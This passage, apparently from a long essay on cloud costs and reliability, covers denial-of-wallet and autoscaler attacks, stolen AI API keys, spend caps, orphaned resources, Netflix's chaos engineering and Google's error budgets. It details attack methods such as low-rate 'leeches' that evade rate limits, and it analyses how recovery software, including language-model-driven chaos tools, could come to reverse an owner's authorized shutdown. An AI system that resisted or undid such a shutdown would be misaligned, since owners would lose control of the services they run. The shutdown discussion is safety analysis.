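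One method is to make each run longer. The researchers timed an AWS function that shrinks uploaded images. It averaged 0.24 seconds for the smallest images (540 pixels) and 9.9 seconds for the largest (8,640 pixels). An owner who accepts very large images may therefore pay for 41 times as much running time per upload.

The other method is to trigger more runs. To avoid real charges, the researchers built a test platform from four desktop computers. One machine triggered more than 130,000 runs on it in an hour. A limit on requests from each address contains a simple flood like this, so the researchers expected attackers to use "leeches", programs that call a function indefinitely at a rate low enough to look like normal use. An attacker could run leeches on many hijacked computers. If the victim's filter adapts to recent traffic, the attacker could also raise the rate gradually so that the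 filter comes to treat the attack as normal.

Kelly and colleagues estimated that 1,000 computers making 2,000 requests an hour would cost a victim about $40,000 in a month. They assumed that each request ran an image function for 2.95 seconds with 512 megabytes of memory. The hourly rate must be for each computer, which gives 1.44 billion runs in 30 days at about $28 per million. If it were the total for all the computers, the bill would be only about $40.

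The estimate also assumes that no filter blocks the traffic and that the owner doesn't stop it. But 1,000 such computers would send about 556 requests a second, which a small company would probably notice. The researchers suggest that the company might mistake the traffic for success. In their scenario, a competitor inflates a startup's usage, then stops once the startup has borrowed money to expand.

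A limit on runs only partly defends against a denial-of-wallet attack. Once the attacker has used up the allowance, real users can't get through either, so the attack becomes a denial of service.

### Attacks on autoscalers

Autoscaled services that rent whole machines are vulnerable too. In a "Yo-Yo" attack, the attacker sends a burst of traffic just long enough to make the service add replicas, then pauses while the victim pays for them to sit idle. Once the service has scaled back down, the attacker sends another burst. The attacker needs little traffic because autoscalers add replicas quickly and remove them slowly.

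Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, considered this regular pattern easy to detect and studied an attacker who picks the best moments instead. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical method for finding the best choice in every state of a system that changes partly at random. In their model, the state is the number of running computing units and the number of requests waiting or in progress. The service's owner can add a unit, remove one or do nothing, and wants to minimize a total cost:

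cost = running units + unused paid time when a unit starts or stops + penalties for late requests + penalties for refused requests

The owner first works out the cheapest policy for ordinary traffic. The attacker then works out in which states extra traffic does enough damage to be worth its cost, and can estimate the current state by timing the service's responses.

With charges by the second or minute, the cheapest policy removed units when requests fell below certain thresholds. With a one-hour minimum charge, the cheapest policy in the researchers' example never removed a unit, because removing one early saved nothing and keeping it helped with the next surge. However, the model does not track how much of a paid hour is left. A real customer could keep a unit until its hour was nearly over and then switch it off, so the result is not a good reason to keep machines forever. The result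 also matters less under per-second billing such as AWS's.

The researchers then attacked a small online shop that ran in Kubernetes on a single computer. Each test lasted two hours, and the attack took place in the second hour. Whenever the service was shrinking but still used at least five units, the attacker sent a two-minute burst at 5, 10 or 20 times the normal customer traffic. When customers arrived in bursts and the provider charged by the minute, the strongest attack raised the bill to 2.6 times its usual level. Charging for a rolling hourly average reduced that to 1.3 times. In a few comparisons, the weakest attack led to a lower bill than no attack, so small differences between tests may be due to chance.

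As a defense, Chamberlain and colleagues made the autoscaler skip about half of its decisions at random, so that an attacker could not predict when the service would grow. The table gives the average number of units billed by the minute when customers arrive at random times.

| Attack traffic | Standard autoscaler | Randomized autoscaler | Added by the attack, standard | Added by the attack, randomized |
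|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 4.41 | – | – |
| 5 times normal | 5.52 | 5.11 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 10 times normal | 6.16 | 6.07 | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| 20 times normal | 7.92 | 8.00 | 3.05 | 3.59 |

Without an attack, the randomized autoscaler cost 9% less than the standard one, but under the strongest attack it cost about 1% more. At every strength, the attack added more units to the randomized service than to the standard one, so the savings came from cheaper everyday scaling, not from resistance to the attack. The researchers present the method only as a proof of concept.

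### Stolen keys and late alarms

In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack. By 2026, thieves were running up large bills for a different reason, to use AI models at someone else's expense. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its instances and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models. AWS charged the agency $14,000 in one day, roughly 1,000 times its usual monthly bill.

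The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that used Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that controlled which models a customer could use, so every model was available by default.

The agency learned of the theft from its credit card, not from AWS. AWS's budget alarms rely on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. The amount spent beyond a limit is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. At $14,000 a day, a 24-hour delay allows $14,000 of extra spending, while a ten-minute delay allows about $97. At its peak, Milkie Way's program made about a billion database reads a minute, which cost $600 a minute, so even a ten-minute delay could have cost the company $6,000.

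An alarm triggered by account activity can go off sooner, because requests to launch an instance or run a model appear in AWS's activity log within minutes, up to a day before their cost appears in the billing data. Customers can also limit what a key allows. If the agency's keys had worked only with Haiku, the thieves could not have used the expensive models.

Calls to AI models also make attacks easier because each one can cost so much. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who sent more than 60,000 requests through a consultant's forgotten project, running up a bill of about $18,400, or roughly 30 cents a request. That is about 11,000 times the cost of one run in Kelly and colleagues' estimate, so an attacker no longer needs a large network of hijacked computers.

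Theft can go unnoticed for longer if the victim doesn't pay for usage. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key from METR, which evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR was not paying for that usage, and nobody noticed the theft for weeks.

### Why providers hesitate to cut customers off

A provider could prevent most large bills by stopping a customer's services once spending reaches a fixed amount, but this would cause an outage. The provider can't always tell from usage alone whether a sudden rise in spending comes from an attack or from the busiest and most profitable day of a shop's year. Some charges are for storing data, and stopping those completely means deleting the data.

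Customers disagree about whether providers should cap their spending. When Google announced spending limits for its Gemini models, due to start in April 2026, a customer named Donald complained on the company's forum that Google should simply charge people and let them pay. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He wants providers to cap spending by default and let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box. The default matters because people like Milkie Way's founder may not know which settings to change.

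The large providers have recently begun to offer firm limits. Google introduced spend caps on July 28, 2026. Nambi (2026) wrote in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. They do this by using quick cost estimates instead of waiting for final billing data. The spend caps left preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

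Each Google cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, including Cloud Run and the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a cap blocks new requests but lets those in progress finish. Storage and running machines continue to cost money. Milkie Way could now cap Cloud Run. Such a cap might have stopped the replicas, and therefore the database reads, but the database is not eligible for a cap.

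Google also makes the customer pay for any spending over a cap that occurs before the cap takes effect. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts the delay at about ten minutes for an earlier type of cap on Gemini. In *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a user reported that charges in May 2026 had reached €1,006.55 despite a limit of €600.

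AWS announced its own spend limits on September 16, 2026, and has released them to a limited number of customers. Each limit covers a whole project, and AWS describes it as the most a customer will pay for that project in a month, before tax. When spending reaches the limit, AWS stops everything in the project. To avoid stopping services over normal variations in use, AWS requires the limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher.

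AWS also offers optional controls that act earlier. About seven days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, AWS can block new resources, which prevents an autoscaler from launching instances. About four days before, it can stop the most expensive resources. These controls suit spending that grows gradually, but the Milkie Way and Bedrock bills built up within about a day, so a forecast would have given little warning.

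Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs on its own network, is testing a similar limit. Customers can have Cloudflare pause Workers, its service for running functions, when monthly spending reaches a set dollar amount (Dubey, 2026, *Cloudflare Spend Limits for a Workers Fleet*). Dubey plans to set one high limit to protect against runaway programs. That limit would not have helped with his recent problem, when five websites used up a shared image-processing allowance and began to return errors.

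Some of these stops are temporary. Google lifts its caps automatically at the start of each month, so a leech that is still calling a function can run up charges again. If someone lifts a cap earlier, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. AWS's early controls can stop an expensive database, but the database service restarts it after seven days, and AWS then stops it again if the project is still likely to reach its limit. If AWS pauses a whole project and the customer does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

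## Cloud resources that nobody owns or deletes

Milkie Way's program ran up its bill within a day, but other cloud charges are so small and steady that they never set off a billing alarm, and they can continue for years. Some of these charges are for orphaned resources, which serve no current purpose or have no known owner. Such resources persist because nobody deletes them, even without a controller to restore them.

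### How a test environment outlives its author

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to test a new payment program. The engineer uses one command to rent two servers, a data disk for each and a public IP address, then points one of the shop's domain names at that address. After the test, the engineer deletes the servers. The disks remain because the engineer had set them to outlast the servers in case one failed during the test. The address and the domain name remain too. A few months later, the engineer leaves the company.

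The next year, a colleague notices two unattached disks on the bill. They may be empty, or they may hold the only copy of some payment records. A program may need one of them for the annual accounts. The colleague can check whether anyone has used the disks lately, but can't prove that nobody will need them.

Creating the disks took one command and put nothing at risk, but deleting one that something needs could cause an outage. Suppose each disk costs $10 a month and an outage would cost $50,000. Deleting a disk saves $120 in a year, so over that year the savings outweigh the risk only if the chance of an outage is below 120 ÷ 50,000, or 0.24%. The colleague has even less reason to take the risk, because the company keeps the savings and the colleague gets the blame for an outage.

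JohnTheodore (2017), who published a cleanup rule for unattached disks, thought disks set to outlast their servers were garbage 99% of the time. That is one engineer's impression, but even if right, a company that deleted 1,000 such disks would lose about 10 that mattered.

Some abandoned cloud resources still have hidden dependencies. The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets* reports that the security company watchTowr tracked about 150 abandoned storage areas on AWS that companies, governments and software projects had once used. In two months, these storage areas received more than 8 million requests, or about 900 a day for each one, including some from programs looking for software updates.

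Cleaning up only part of an environment can be worse than leaving it alone. If a company gives up a rented resource but leaves its domain name pointing to it, someone else may be able to claim the resource and publish pages under the company's name. Starting in January 2020, *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) monitored 1.5 million cloud resources used by large organizations and found that attackers had taken over hundreds of domains belonging to governments, universities and companies through abandoned resources.

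Microsoft's engineers faced the same uncertainty about a decade ago, when they were preparing to move the company's own servers to the cloud and often didn't know who owned a particular server. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* describes how they switched off relatively inactive servers and waited for someone to complain. They had expected to find a few unused machines, but about 15% of all their machines turned out to be unused. Unlike deletion, switching a server off is easy to reverse. But the test can miss rare uses, because nobody may complain for eleven months about a server needed only for the annual accounts.

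An orphaned disk counts as unintended resource acquisition because the definition covers keeping resources as well as gaining them. It isn't shutdown resistance, though, because nobody has tried to delete the disk and the first attempt would probably work.

### What estimates of waste count

Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology costs, reports that 29% of cloud spending is wasted. According to TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%*, the figure comes from a survey of 753 people who use or make decisions about cloud services, 62% of them in the United States. They estimated what share of spending was avoidable or brought no useful value. The figure covers rented infrastructure and development platforms, but not subscription software.

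Flexera did not inspect anyone's servers, and it has a commercial interest in showing that waste is common. The estimate has changed little since 2021, when it was 30%. This year's rise, which Flexera attributes to AI, was the first in five years.

The figure also covers much more than abandoned resources. Flexera's *Cloud cost management isn’t just about cutting waste* lists oversized resources, underused services, poor forecasts and unused discounts among the causes of waste. By that standard, an online shop that pays full price for a busy server may be wasting money, even though it needs the server to stay online.

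Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, measured activity on a sample of nearly 4,000 physical servers in company data centers and found that 30% were comatose. They called a server comatose if it had delivered no information or computing services for at least six months, excluding machines that were waiting to enter service. They warned that low processor and memory use can't establish that a server is comatose, and that operators also need to check whether users or other programs still send it work.

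*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) added seven facilities to the earlier sample. In those facilities, 23% of physical servers were comatose, and the share was 25% across the old and new samples combined. The data now covered more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines (Koomey, *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*). About 30% of the virtual machines were comatose, so the problem did not depend on owning hardware.

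After the owners saw the first results, the share of physical servers that were comatose fell from 34% to 8% in a year at the four original facilities that still shared their data. Most of those servers were therefore not hard to remove once someone had evidence they were unused.

These percentages are old and may not apply to other companies, because all the data came from customers of TSO Logic, which sold software for finding unused servers. In 2015, Koomey and Taylor applied the 30% to all the world's servers, about 35 million at the time, and estimated that 10 million were comatose. The 2017 report is also unclear about its observation period. It gives the period as six months but counts 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, which add up to 60 days.

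### Idle, oversized and ownerless

Suppose the shop also has a test server that runs all night although its testers work only by day, and a web server that never uses more than 4% of its processor. Both have owners, who can decide to put the test server on a timer and move the web server's program to a smaller machine. Microsoft made both changes to its own systems. The departed engineer's disks have no owner, so the shop must first find someone with the authority and knowledge to decide what to do with them.

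People who work on waste often don't distinguish between these categories. One of the Microsoft engineers spoke of "orphaned, or underutilized, resources" and gave examples of servers that were doing real work but using less than 5% of their processors.

Most of the recent measurements are of idle resources, which may still have an owner. *NotebookOS* (2025) examined GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, on a platform where users reserve them for interactive programming sessions. Nearly 70% of the GPUs sat idle for the entire session. At the end of the three months studied, about 15% of the reserved GPUs were in use. Even so, every session had a user who could have ended it.

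People have less reason to end a session if they never see its cost. *Evaluating virtual hosted desktops for graphics-intensive astronomy* (2018) discusses Australia's Nectar Research Cloud, which researchers could use without being billed. On many such services, users could reserve nearly all the capacity while using as little as 10% of it.

Even detailed records of activity can't identify ownerless resources. *Coach* (2025) analyzed two weeks of data from May 2024 on more than a million virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It divides unused capacity into capacity that no customer has rented, capacity that Azure can't rent out because the server has run short of another resource, and capacity that customers have rented but aren't using. The shop's idle test server and an abandoned one would both be in the last group, and someone would have to ask whether anybody still wants them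 to tell them apart.

Microsoft's deletion counts suggest how many unused resources a large company can accumulate. By September 2024, it had removed 730,000 unused apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate accounts with their own users and settings, Techzine reported. The tenant count had reached 6.3 million by the following April, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). Microsoft did this for security, because attackers can use a forgotten account to reach other systems. The counts don't show what share of all tenants were unused or how much they cost.

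Deleting one unused resource can save little. In a trial by one Microsoft finance group, engineers removed 233 resources and saved just over $15,000 a month, or about $64 each. Two hours of an engineer's time spent checking whether a disk is needed could easily cost more than the disk does in a month, so it makes sense to automate the search.

### Janitor Monkey

The simplest remedy is an ownership tag, a label on each resource that names its owner. A tag that names a person becomes useless when that person leaves, so a team's name is safer. Tags alone don't delete anything, but a cleanup program can use them to contact the owners.

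Netflix (2011) described a program called Janitor Monkey, which searched the company's AWS account for unused resources and deleted them. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) explains that each type of resource had its own rules, and a resource that met any one of them became a candidate for deletion. A disk qualified after 30 days without being attached to a server. Janitor Monkey then scheduled the deletion and emailed the owner, typically two days ahead. It deleted the disk unless the owner excluded it. Janitor Monkey removed more than 5,000 resources in a year.

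Much of the benefit of a short deadline is that someone can still answer questions about the resource. At the online shop, Janitor Monkey would have emailed the engineer about a month after the test, when the engineer still worked there and probably remembered what was on the disks, whereas a year later nobody at the company knew.

Later tools vary in how much they check before deleting a resource. Netflix's replacement for Janitor Monkey, *Swabbie*, checks each resource again just before deleting it and keeps any that are back in use. Its sample rules for a group of servers require that the group be empty and have received no traffic from the load balancer for more than 45 days. The British Ministry of Justice's *AMI and EBS cleanup* procedure starts with a trial run that only lists what it would delete, and a team must approve the real one. Commvault's *Automated AMI and EBS Snapshot Cleanup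 for Amazon EC2* describes a commercial product that searches every six hours for orphaned backup copies and server images, and by default deletes those at least 15 days old.

Such caution is reasonable, because a cleanup program can delete far more than one person would by hand. Microsoft's Azure DevOps, a service for software developers, ran a daily job that deleted old copies of databases. In May 2023, a typing error in an update made the job delete the server that hosted the databases instead of a single old copy. The deletion destroyed 17 databases in active use, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*. Microsoft had run the update internally without trouble, and the error took effect only where the job found a copy old enough to delete. The outage in southern Brazil lasted more than 10 hours, according to TechRadar's *Major Microsoft Azure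 outage was caused by a simple typo*.

### Expiry dates and leases

Janitor Monkey had to recognize that a disk was unused. An expiry date removes that need, because the resource is deleted on a set day unless someone extends the date. If the payment test had expired after 60 days, its servers, disks and address could all have been deleted together, even if the engineer had already left. Swabbie's sample rules also make an expired group of servers eligible for deletion, whether or not it is empty.

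A lease gives a resource an expiry date that its owner can keep renewing. Candea and Fox proposed leases to deal with programs that hang, and a company can also use them for resources whose owners leave or forget about them. Apps4.Pro's *Container Attestation* recommends regular reviews of shared workspaces in the office suite Microsoft 365. The owner checks whether the workspace is still needed and whether its listed owners are correct, then renews it, archives it or marks it for deletion. Microsoft reviews its own virtual machines every six months and asks who still uses them.

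Ordinary cloud rentals continue until someone ends them, so neglect leaves a company with too many resources. If a resource has an expiry date, neglect can instead delete something the company needs. This happened to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in May 2024. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff had left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund in early 2023. Google's software filled in a default term of one year and deleted the private cloud when the year was over.

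Google would have warned UniSuper before a deletion the fund had requested, but it sent no warning this time because the blank field had triggered the deletion. UniSuper lost access on May 2 and came back online on May 15, according to TechSpot. Backups in a separate Google storage service survived and helped with the recovery.

Expiry suits a test environment because losing one does little harm. A pension fund's main systems are safer if someone has to decide to delete them. For resources between these extremes, a company can combine expiry with a warning and a period when the resource is off but recoverable, as in Microsoft's scream test. A two-day warning like Janitor Monkey's would probably have saved UniSuper's private cloud.

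A lease shows whether people still want a resource only if a person renews it. The leases that EC2's server manager renews automatically show only that the manager and the servers are working. If the departed engineer had left a script running to renew the lease on the test disks, the disks would have remained, just as they did without a lease.

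## Netflix's Chaos Monkey: killing servers on purpose

Before Janitor Monkey, Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that terminates servers at random while customers are using the service. Its purpose is to push engineers to build services that can lose a server without customers noticing. Fragile designs don't last long, and the services that remain are hard to stop by killing servers. Netflix might therefore seem to be selecting for software that resists shutdown, although nobody there had that aim.

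### How it started

Netflix began moving from its own data center to the cloud in 2008. It expected fewer interruptions, because each service would run on many small servers instead of a few large ones. In *What chaos engineering is and isn't*, Casey Rosenthal, who later led the company's chaos engineering team, writes that this improvement didn't come. Cloud servers often disappeared, and losing one could still interrupt a service. Ali Basiri, another Netflix engineer, said in TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering* that a server might last days or weeks instead of months or years, and could vanish in the middle of the night.

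Netflix couldn't prevent these losses, but it could arrange for engineers to deal with them at a convenient time. It compared the problem to a flat tire. A driver may not know whether the spare is inflated or how to fit it, and could find out by puncturing a tire in the driveway every Sunday afternoon. This would be expensive with a car, but a similar drill in the cloud is almost free.

Chaos Monkey starts with a list of Netflix's running services. Ariel Tseitlin, then the company's director of cloud solutions, explained in ACM Queue in 2013 that it randomly selects instances every hour and terminates them with ordinary AWS commands. It runs only during working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. A service's owners can change the probability of termination or opt out.

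Netflix engineers operate the services they write, so they have to get up when one breaks at night. If a service depends on a single server, Chaos Monkey will probably expose the weakness during the day, before a real failure does so at night. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) report in *Chaos Engineering* that all Netflix engineers had come to design routinely for the loss of an instance. Killing servers also means that recovery code runs regularly, as it does in crash-only software, where every start uses it.

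Netflix applied more direct pressure with a program called Conformity Monkey. It found and shut down instances that didn't belong to an autoscaling group, so that their owners would relaunch them properly.

### From one server to a whole region

Netflix next built Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an AWS zone by disconnecting the zone's instances from the network or terminating them all. In 2013 engineers still ran it by hand, because they had not finished the system that would rebalance the load afterward.

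On December 24, 2012, AWS's load balancers failed across a region, and Netflix customers could not choose or start videos. Netflix responded with Chaos Kong, an exercise that rehearses the loss of an entire region. AWS would not let Netflix switch off a region that other customers were using, so Netflix engineers simulate the loss by redirecting one region's requests to the others, and check that customers can still start videos. At the time of the 2017 paper, Netflix used three regions, in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and ran the exercise monthly.

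A server that responds slowly, or responds to only some requests, is harder to simulate than one that has stopped running. Netflix built Latency Monkey to add delays between services, but *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* (Hochstein, 2018) describes it as too dangerous. Engineers later used Failure Injection Testing, which makes selected requests fail or slow down. They can limit the tests to a single customer account or a percentage of traffic.

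### How an experiment works

Netflix's engineers named the practice chaos engineering. Their main measurement is the number of customers who successfully start a video each second. This number follows a predictable daily pattern, so an unexpected drop indicates trouble whatever the cause.

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, work through a test of "bookmarks", the service that remembers where a viewer stopped. Without it, videos should simply start from the beginning. The test has four steps:

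1. Engineers define normal behavior as the usual rate of successful video starts.
2. They predict that this rate will hold if bookmarks fails.
3. Software assigns 1% of users at random to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group. Each group gets its own two-server copy of the system that calls bookmarks, which normally has 180 servers. In the experimental group, every call to bookmarks returns an error.
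4. The software compares the groups. If video starts differ by more than chance would explain, the prediction was wrong and engineers have a weakness to repair.

Several rules limit the damage. Experiments run on weekdays from 9 to 5, and together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region. None may run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a troubled region. The software receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second, and ends an experiment early if customers in the experimental group suffer too much. Tseitlin adds that during a real incident staff must stop all automation that causes failures, because it would further weaken a system already in trouble.

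Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes an experiment in which engineers added a 30-millisecond delay to some of the traffic between Subscriber, which handles user accounts and logins, and its cache. They expected no significant effect on customers, but the measurements departed from normal when the delay applied to half the traffic. The engineers identified several remedies, including a smaller thread pool in another service, and later experiments confirmed that the system had become more resilient.

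### Whether it prevents outages

InfoQ (2014) reported that during AWS maintenance that year, 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers rebooted and 22 did not come back online. Netflix's automation replaced all 22 with little human help, and the company had no downtime over the maintenance weekend.

On September 20, 2015, DynamoDB failed in one AWS region, and more than 20 other AWS services failed with it. Netflix reported only a brief "blip" and credited its Chaos Kong exercises. A spokesman quoted in TechRepublic's *AWS outage* said the company had avoided "significant impact". But *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) named Netflix among the customers that had problems. The exercises may have shortened the interruption without preventing it.

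Netflix still had an outage in 2012, when it was already using Chaos Monkey. An AWS zone became unavailable, and a flaw in Netflix's own load-balancing software kept sending traffic to it, according to the company's analysis, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012).

We can't tell from these cases how many outages the practice prevents, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. In their book *Chaos Engineering*, Rosenthal and Jones (2020) say it is hard to show that chaos engineering improved a service's availability when other things changed at the same time. They also expect the most obvious gains to fade, because better availability leaves room for other business pressures.

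The survey evidence is weak too. Gremlin's *State of Chaos Engineering* reports availability above 99.9% for teams that frequently run experiments, but Gremlin sells tools for such experiments. Its report draws on just over 400 respondents and its own product data, according to InfoQ's *Gremlin Releases State of Chaos Engineering 2021 Report* (2021). Teams with reliable services may simply be more willing to experiment on them. Much of the practical advice also comes from vendors, whose websites supplied 32 of the 50 practitioner sources reviewed in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025). Only 16 of the 50 dealt with running experiments in production, one of Netflix's four original principles, and several authors thought it too risky.

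There is better evidence that the experiments find faults. The 2019 paper reports timeouts that engineers had set incorrectly and services that turned out to be more essential than their owners intended, though it doesn't compare the number of outages before and after the experiments. It also describes an experiment in which the rest of Netflix's system coped when one service returned errors. The experiment missed a different failure that occurred in a real incident, when none of that service's servers appeared in the company's internal directory.

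### Random killing as selection

Suppose Chaos Monkey kills each server with probability 0.01 on every working day, independently of the others, and there are 250 working days in a year. A service on one server has a 0.99²⁵⁰ chance of lasting the year without interruption, or about 0.08. If automation replaces any lost server before the next day, a service on three servers goes down only when all three are killed on the same day. The chance of that on any given day is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the service has a (1 − 0.000001)²⁵⁰ chance of lasting the year, or about 0.99975.

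| Design | Chance of a year without interruption |
|---|---|
| One server | 0.08 |
| Two servers, replaced daily | 0.975 |
| Three servers, replaced daily | 0.99975 |
| Three servers, never replaced | 0.22 |

The last row shows that spare copies alone don't help much. Without replacement, the service lasts the year only if at least one of its original three servers does. Killing servers therefore favors services that combine spare copies with automatic replacement.

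If a company has 100 one-server services, about 92 will be interrupted in the first year. If it has 100 services with three servers replaced daily, the chance that even one will be interrupted is about 1 in 40. Engineers redesign or drop the fragile services and use the three-server design for new ones, so after a few years nearly all the company's services can survive the loss of a server. This is a kind of selection, because designs vary, Chaos Monkey exposes the fragile ones, and engineers copy those that last.

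Chaos Monkey works only through people, because the services it interrupts don't redesign themselves. Rosenthal similarly distinguishes chaos engineering from "anti-fragility", the idea that random stress makes a system stronger. He argues that chaos engineering teaches the people who run a system about dangers already in it.

The pressure is also uneven. Owners can opt out of Chaos Monkey. Netflix's engineers later offered a more advanced system that let teams design their own experiments, but few teams used it regularly, so the engineers built software to generate experiments automatically. That software skips any test it classes as unsafe, such as making a service fail when the program that calls it has no fallback. The automated experiments therefore miss some of the most fragile arrangements, though engineers can see these marked as unsafe on a screen.

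### Losing parts and ending the service

The three-server service could be built in two ways. In the first version, a controller keeps three servers running as long as a stored record specifies three. The second version adds a script that recreates the record if anyone deletes it. Chaos Monkey kills servers but never touches the record, so both versions have the same 0.99975 chance of lasting the year. Since the script doesn't improve those odds, the test gives engineers no reason to copy it. The owner of the first version can still shut it down by deleting the record, however many years of random killing it has survived.

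An early Netflix blog post, quoted in Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*, called the design the "Rambo Architecture" and said each system must be able to succeed "no matter what, even all on its own". This wording suggests a broader ambition than the post's example, in which the recommendations system fails and the rest of Netflix still responds to customers, with lower quality. The experiments that Basiri and colleagues listed in the 2017 paper also concern failures: lost instances, slow or failed requests between services, a failed internal service and an unavailable region. None of them imitates an owner's decision to end a service, so being able to survive such a decision would not help a service in these tests.

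The engineers who make the repairs are another safeguard. They know the purpose is to keep customers watching, and most would treat a script that reversed an authorized shutdown as a bug. This safeguard weakens as people do less of the work. *ChaosEater* (2025) uses language models to carry out the whole cycle of chaos engineering on Kubernetes. Its prompts instruct a model to define normal behavior by something measurable, such as the number of Pods. If an owner deliberately reduced a service from three Pods to none, the service would look broken by that measure alone, and a model trying to keep it steady would need other information to recognize the owner's decision.

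### When the selection could spill over

The restoring script would become an advantage if a test imitated a stop. Suppose the company wants to prepare for accidental deletions, so it starts deleting each service's record with probability 0.01 a day. The version without the script would have about a 0.08 chance of lasting the year, the same as a service with one server. The version with the script would keep running if it restored the record before the servers shut down. Engineers would then have a good reason to add the script to every service, and each would also come back after an authorized deletion.

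To test for the failure Netflix missed, engineers might reasonably remove all of a service's servers from the directory and see what happens. If they responded by writing software that always puts the servers back, that software would also reverse an administrator's deliberate removal. They could avoid this by giving administrators a separate way to record an authorized stop and making the recovery software check for that record before it acts. Puppet did not check for such a record before it restarted Reddit's autoscaler.

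Resistance to shutdown can also build up if nobody rehearses a full shutdown. Engineers add recovery mechanisms for many reasons besides passing tests, and some will interfere with shutting the service down. Suppose a team adds one mechanism a year, and each has a 5% chance of reversing a full shutdown. After ten years, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team shut the service down completely once a year and fixed whatever brought it back, the chance would never rise much above 5%.

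In such a rehearsal, the team would stop the service by the documented method, confirm that every copy and every charge had ended, wait to see whether anything returned, and then restart the service. The wait has to outlast the slowest mechanism that might restore it. Argo CD acts within seconds, but Puppet ran every half hour at Reddit, and AWS restarts some stopped databases after seven days. Basiri and colleagues' argument for experimenting in production applies here too. Rehearsing on a test copy would be less disruptive, but a test copy never reproduces everything and might lack the delivery pipeline that reinstalls the real service.

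Netflix also runs experiments on whole services. When engineers make every call to the bookmarks service fail, the service itself keeps running. They learn whether the rest of Netflix can manage without it, but not whether it would stay off if they shut it down. The test still makes an unwanted service easier to shut down, because its owner is less likely to keep it running for fear of breaking something else. Google's planned outages also reveal which other programs depend on a service.

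Chaos Kong likewise moves customers out of a region but leaves the region itself running. A company could go further by shutting down its own services there after moving their traffic, then watching for any that came back. It would have less spare capacity until it restarted them, so a rehearsal long enough to catch a service that restarts after seven days would be risky.

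## Google's error budgets: an uptime target that can be met

Engineers can always make a service a little harder to interrupt by adding servers, regions or recovery software. Netflix finds weaknesses by killing servers at random, but this doesn't show when a service is reliable enough. Google's engineers decide that in advance by giving each service a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and they try not to exceed it by much. The target is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met, after which more effort or resources gain nothing.

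### Why 100% is the wrong target

Google's engineers explain their reasons in *Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016), named after the company's term for the work of keeping services running. *Tenets of SRE*, O'Reilly's excerpt from the book's introduction, calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

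Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. According to Google's chapter *Embracing Risk*, one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. The cost includes spare machines and the time of engineers who could have been building new features.

Users gain less from each added nine of uptime, because their requests also depend on a phone and an internet provider. Google found that providers typically lose between 0.01% and 1% of traffic. If a phone works 99% of the time, raising a service's uptime from 99.99% to 99.999% gives the phone's owner about nine more successful requests in every 100,000.

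Google also calculates what an improvement in availability is worth. If a service earns $1 million and every request is worth the same, going from 99.9% to 99.99% saves 0.09% of the requests, worth $900. The improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that.

A service that must never fail can't be changed, because any change might break it. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says that changes, such as new features, security patches and new hardware, are the largest source of outages.

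### The error budget

A service-level objective is a stated reliability target for a service over a set period. The error budget is the amount of failure it allows:

error budget = 100% − service-level objective

With an objective of 99.9%, the budget is 0.1%. If the service receives 3 million requests in the period, 3,000 of them may fail. If requests arrive at a steady rate, engineers can also express the budget as minutes of complete outage. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget for that period is 43.2 minutes.

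| Objective | Failures allowed in 3 million requests | Full outage allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
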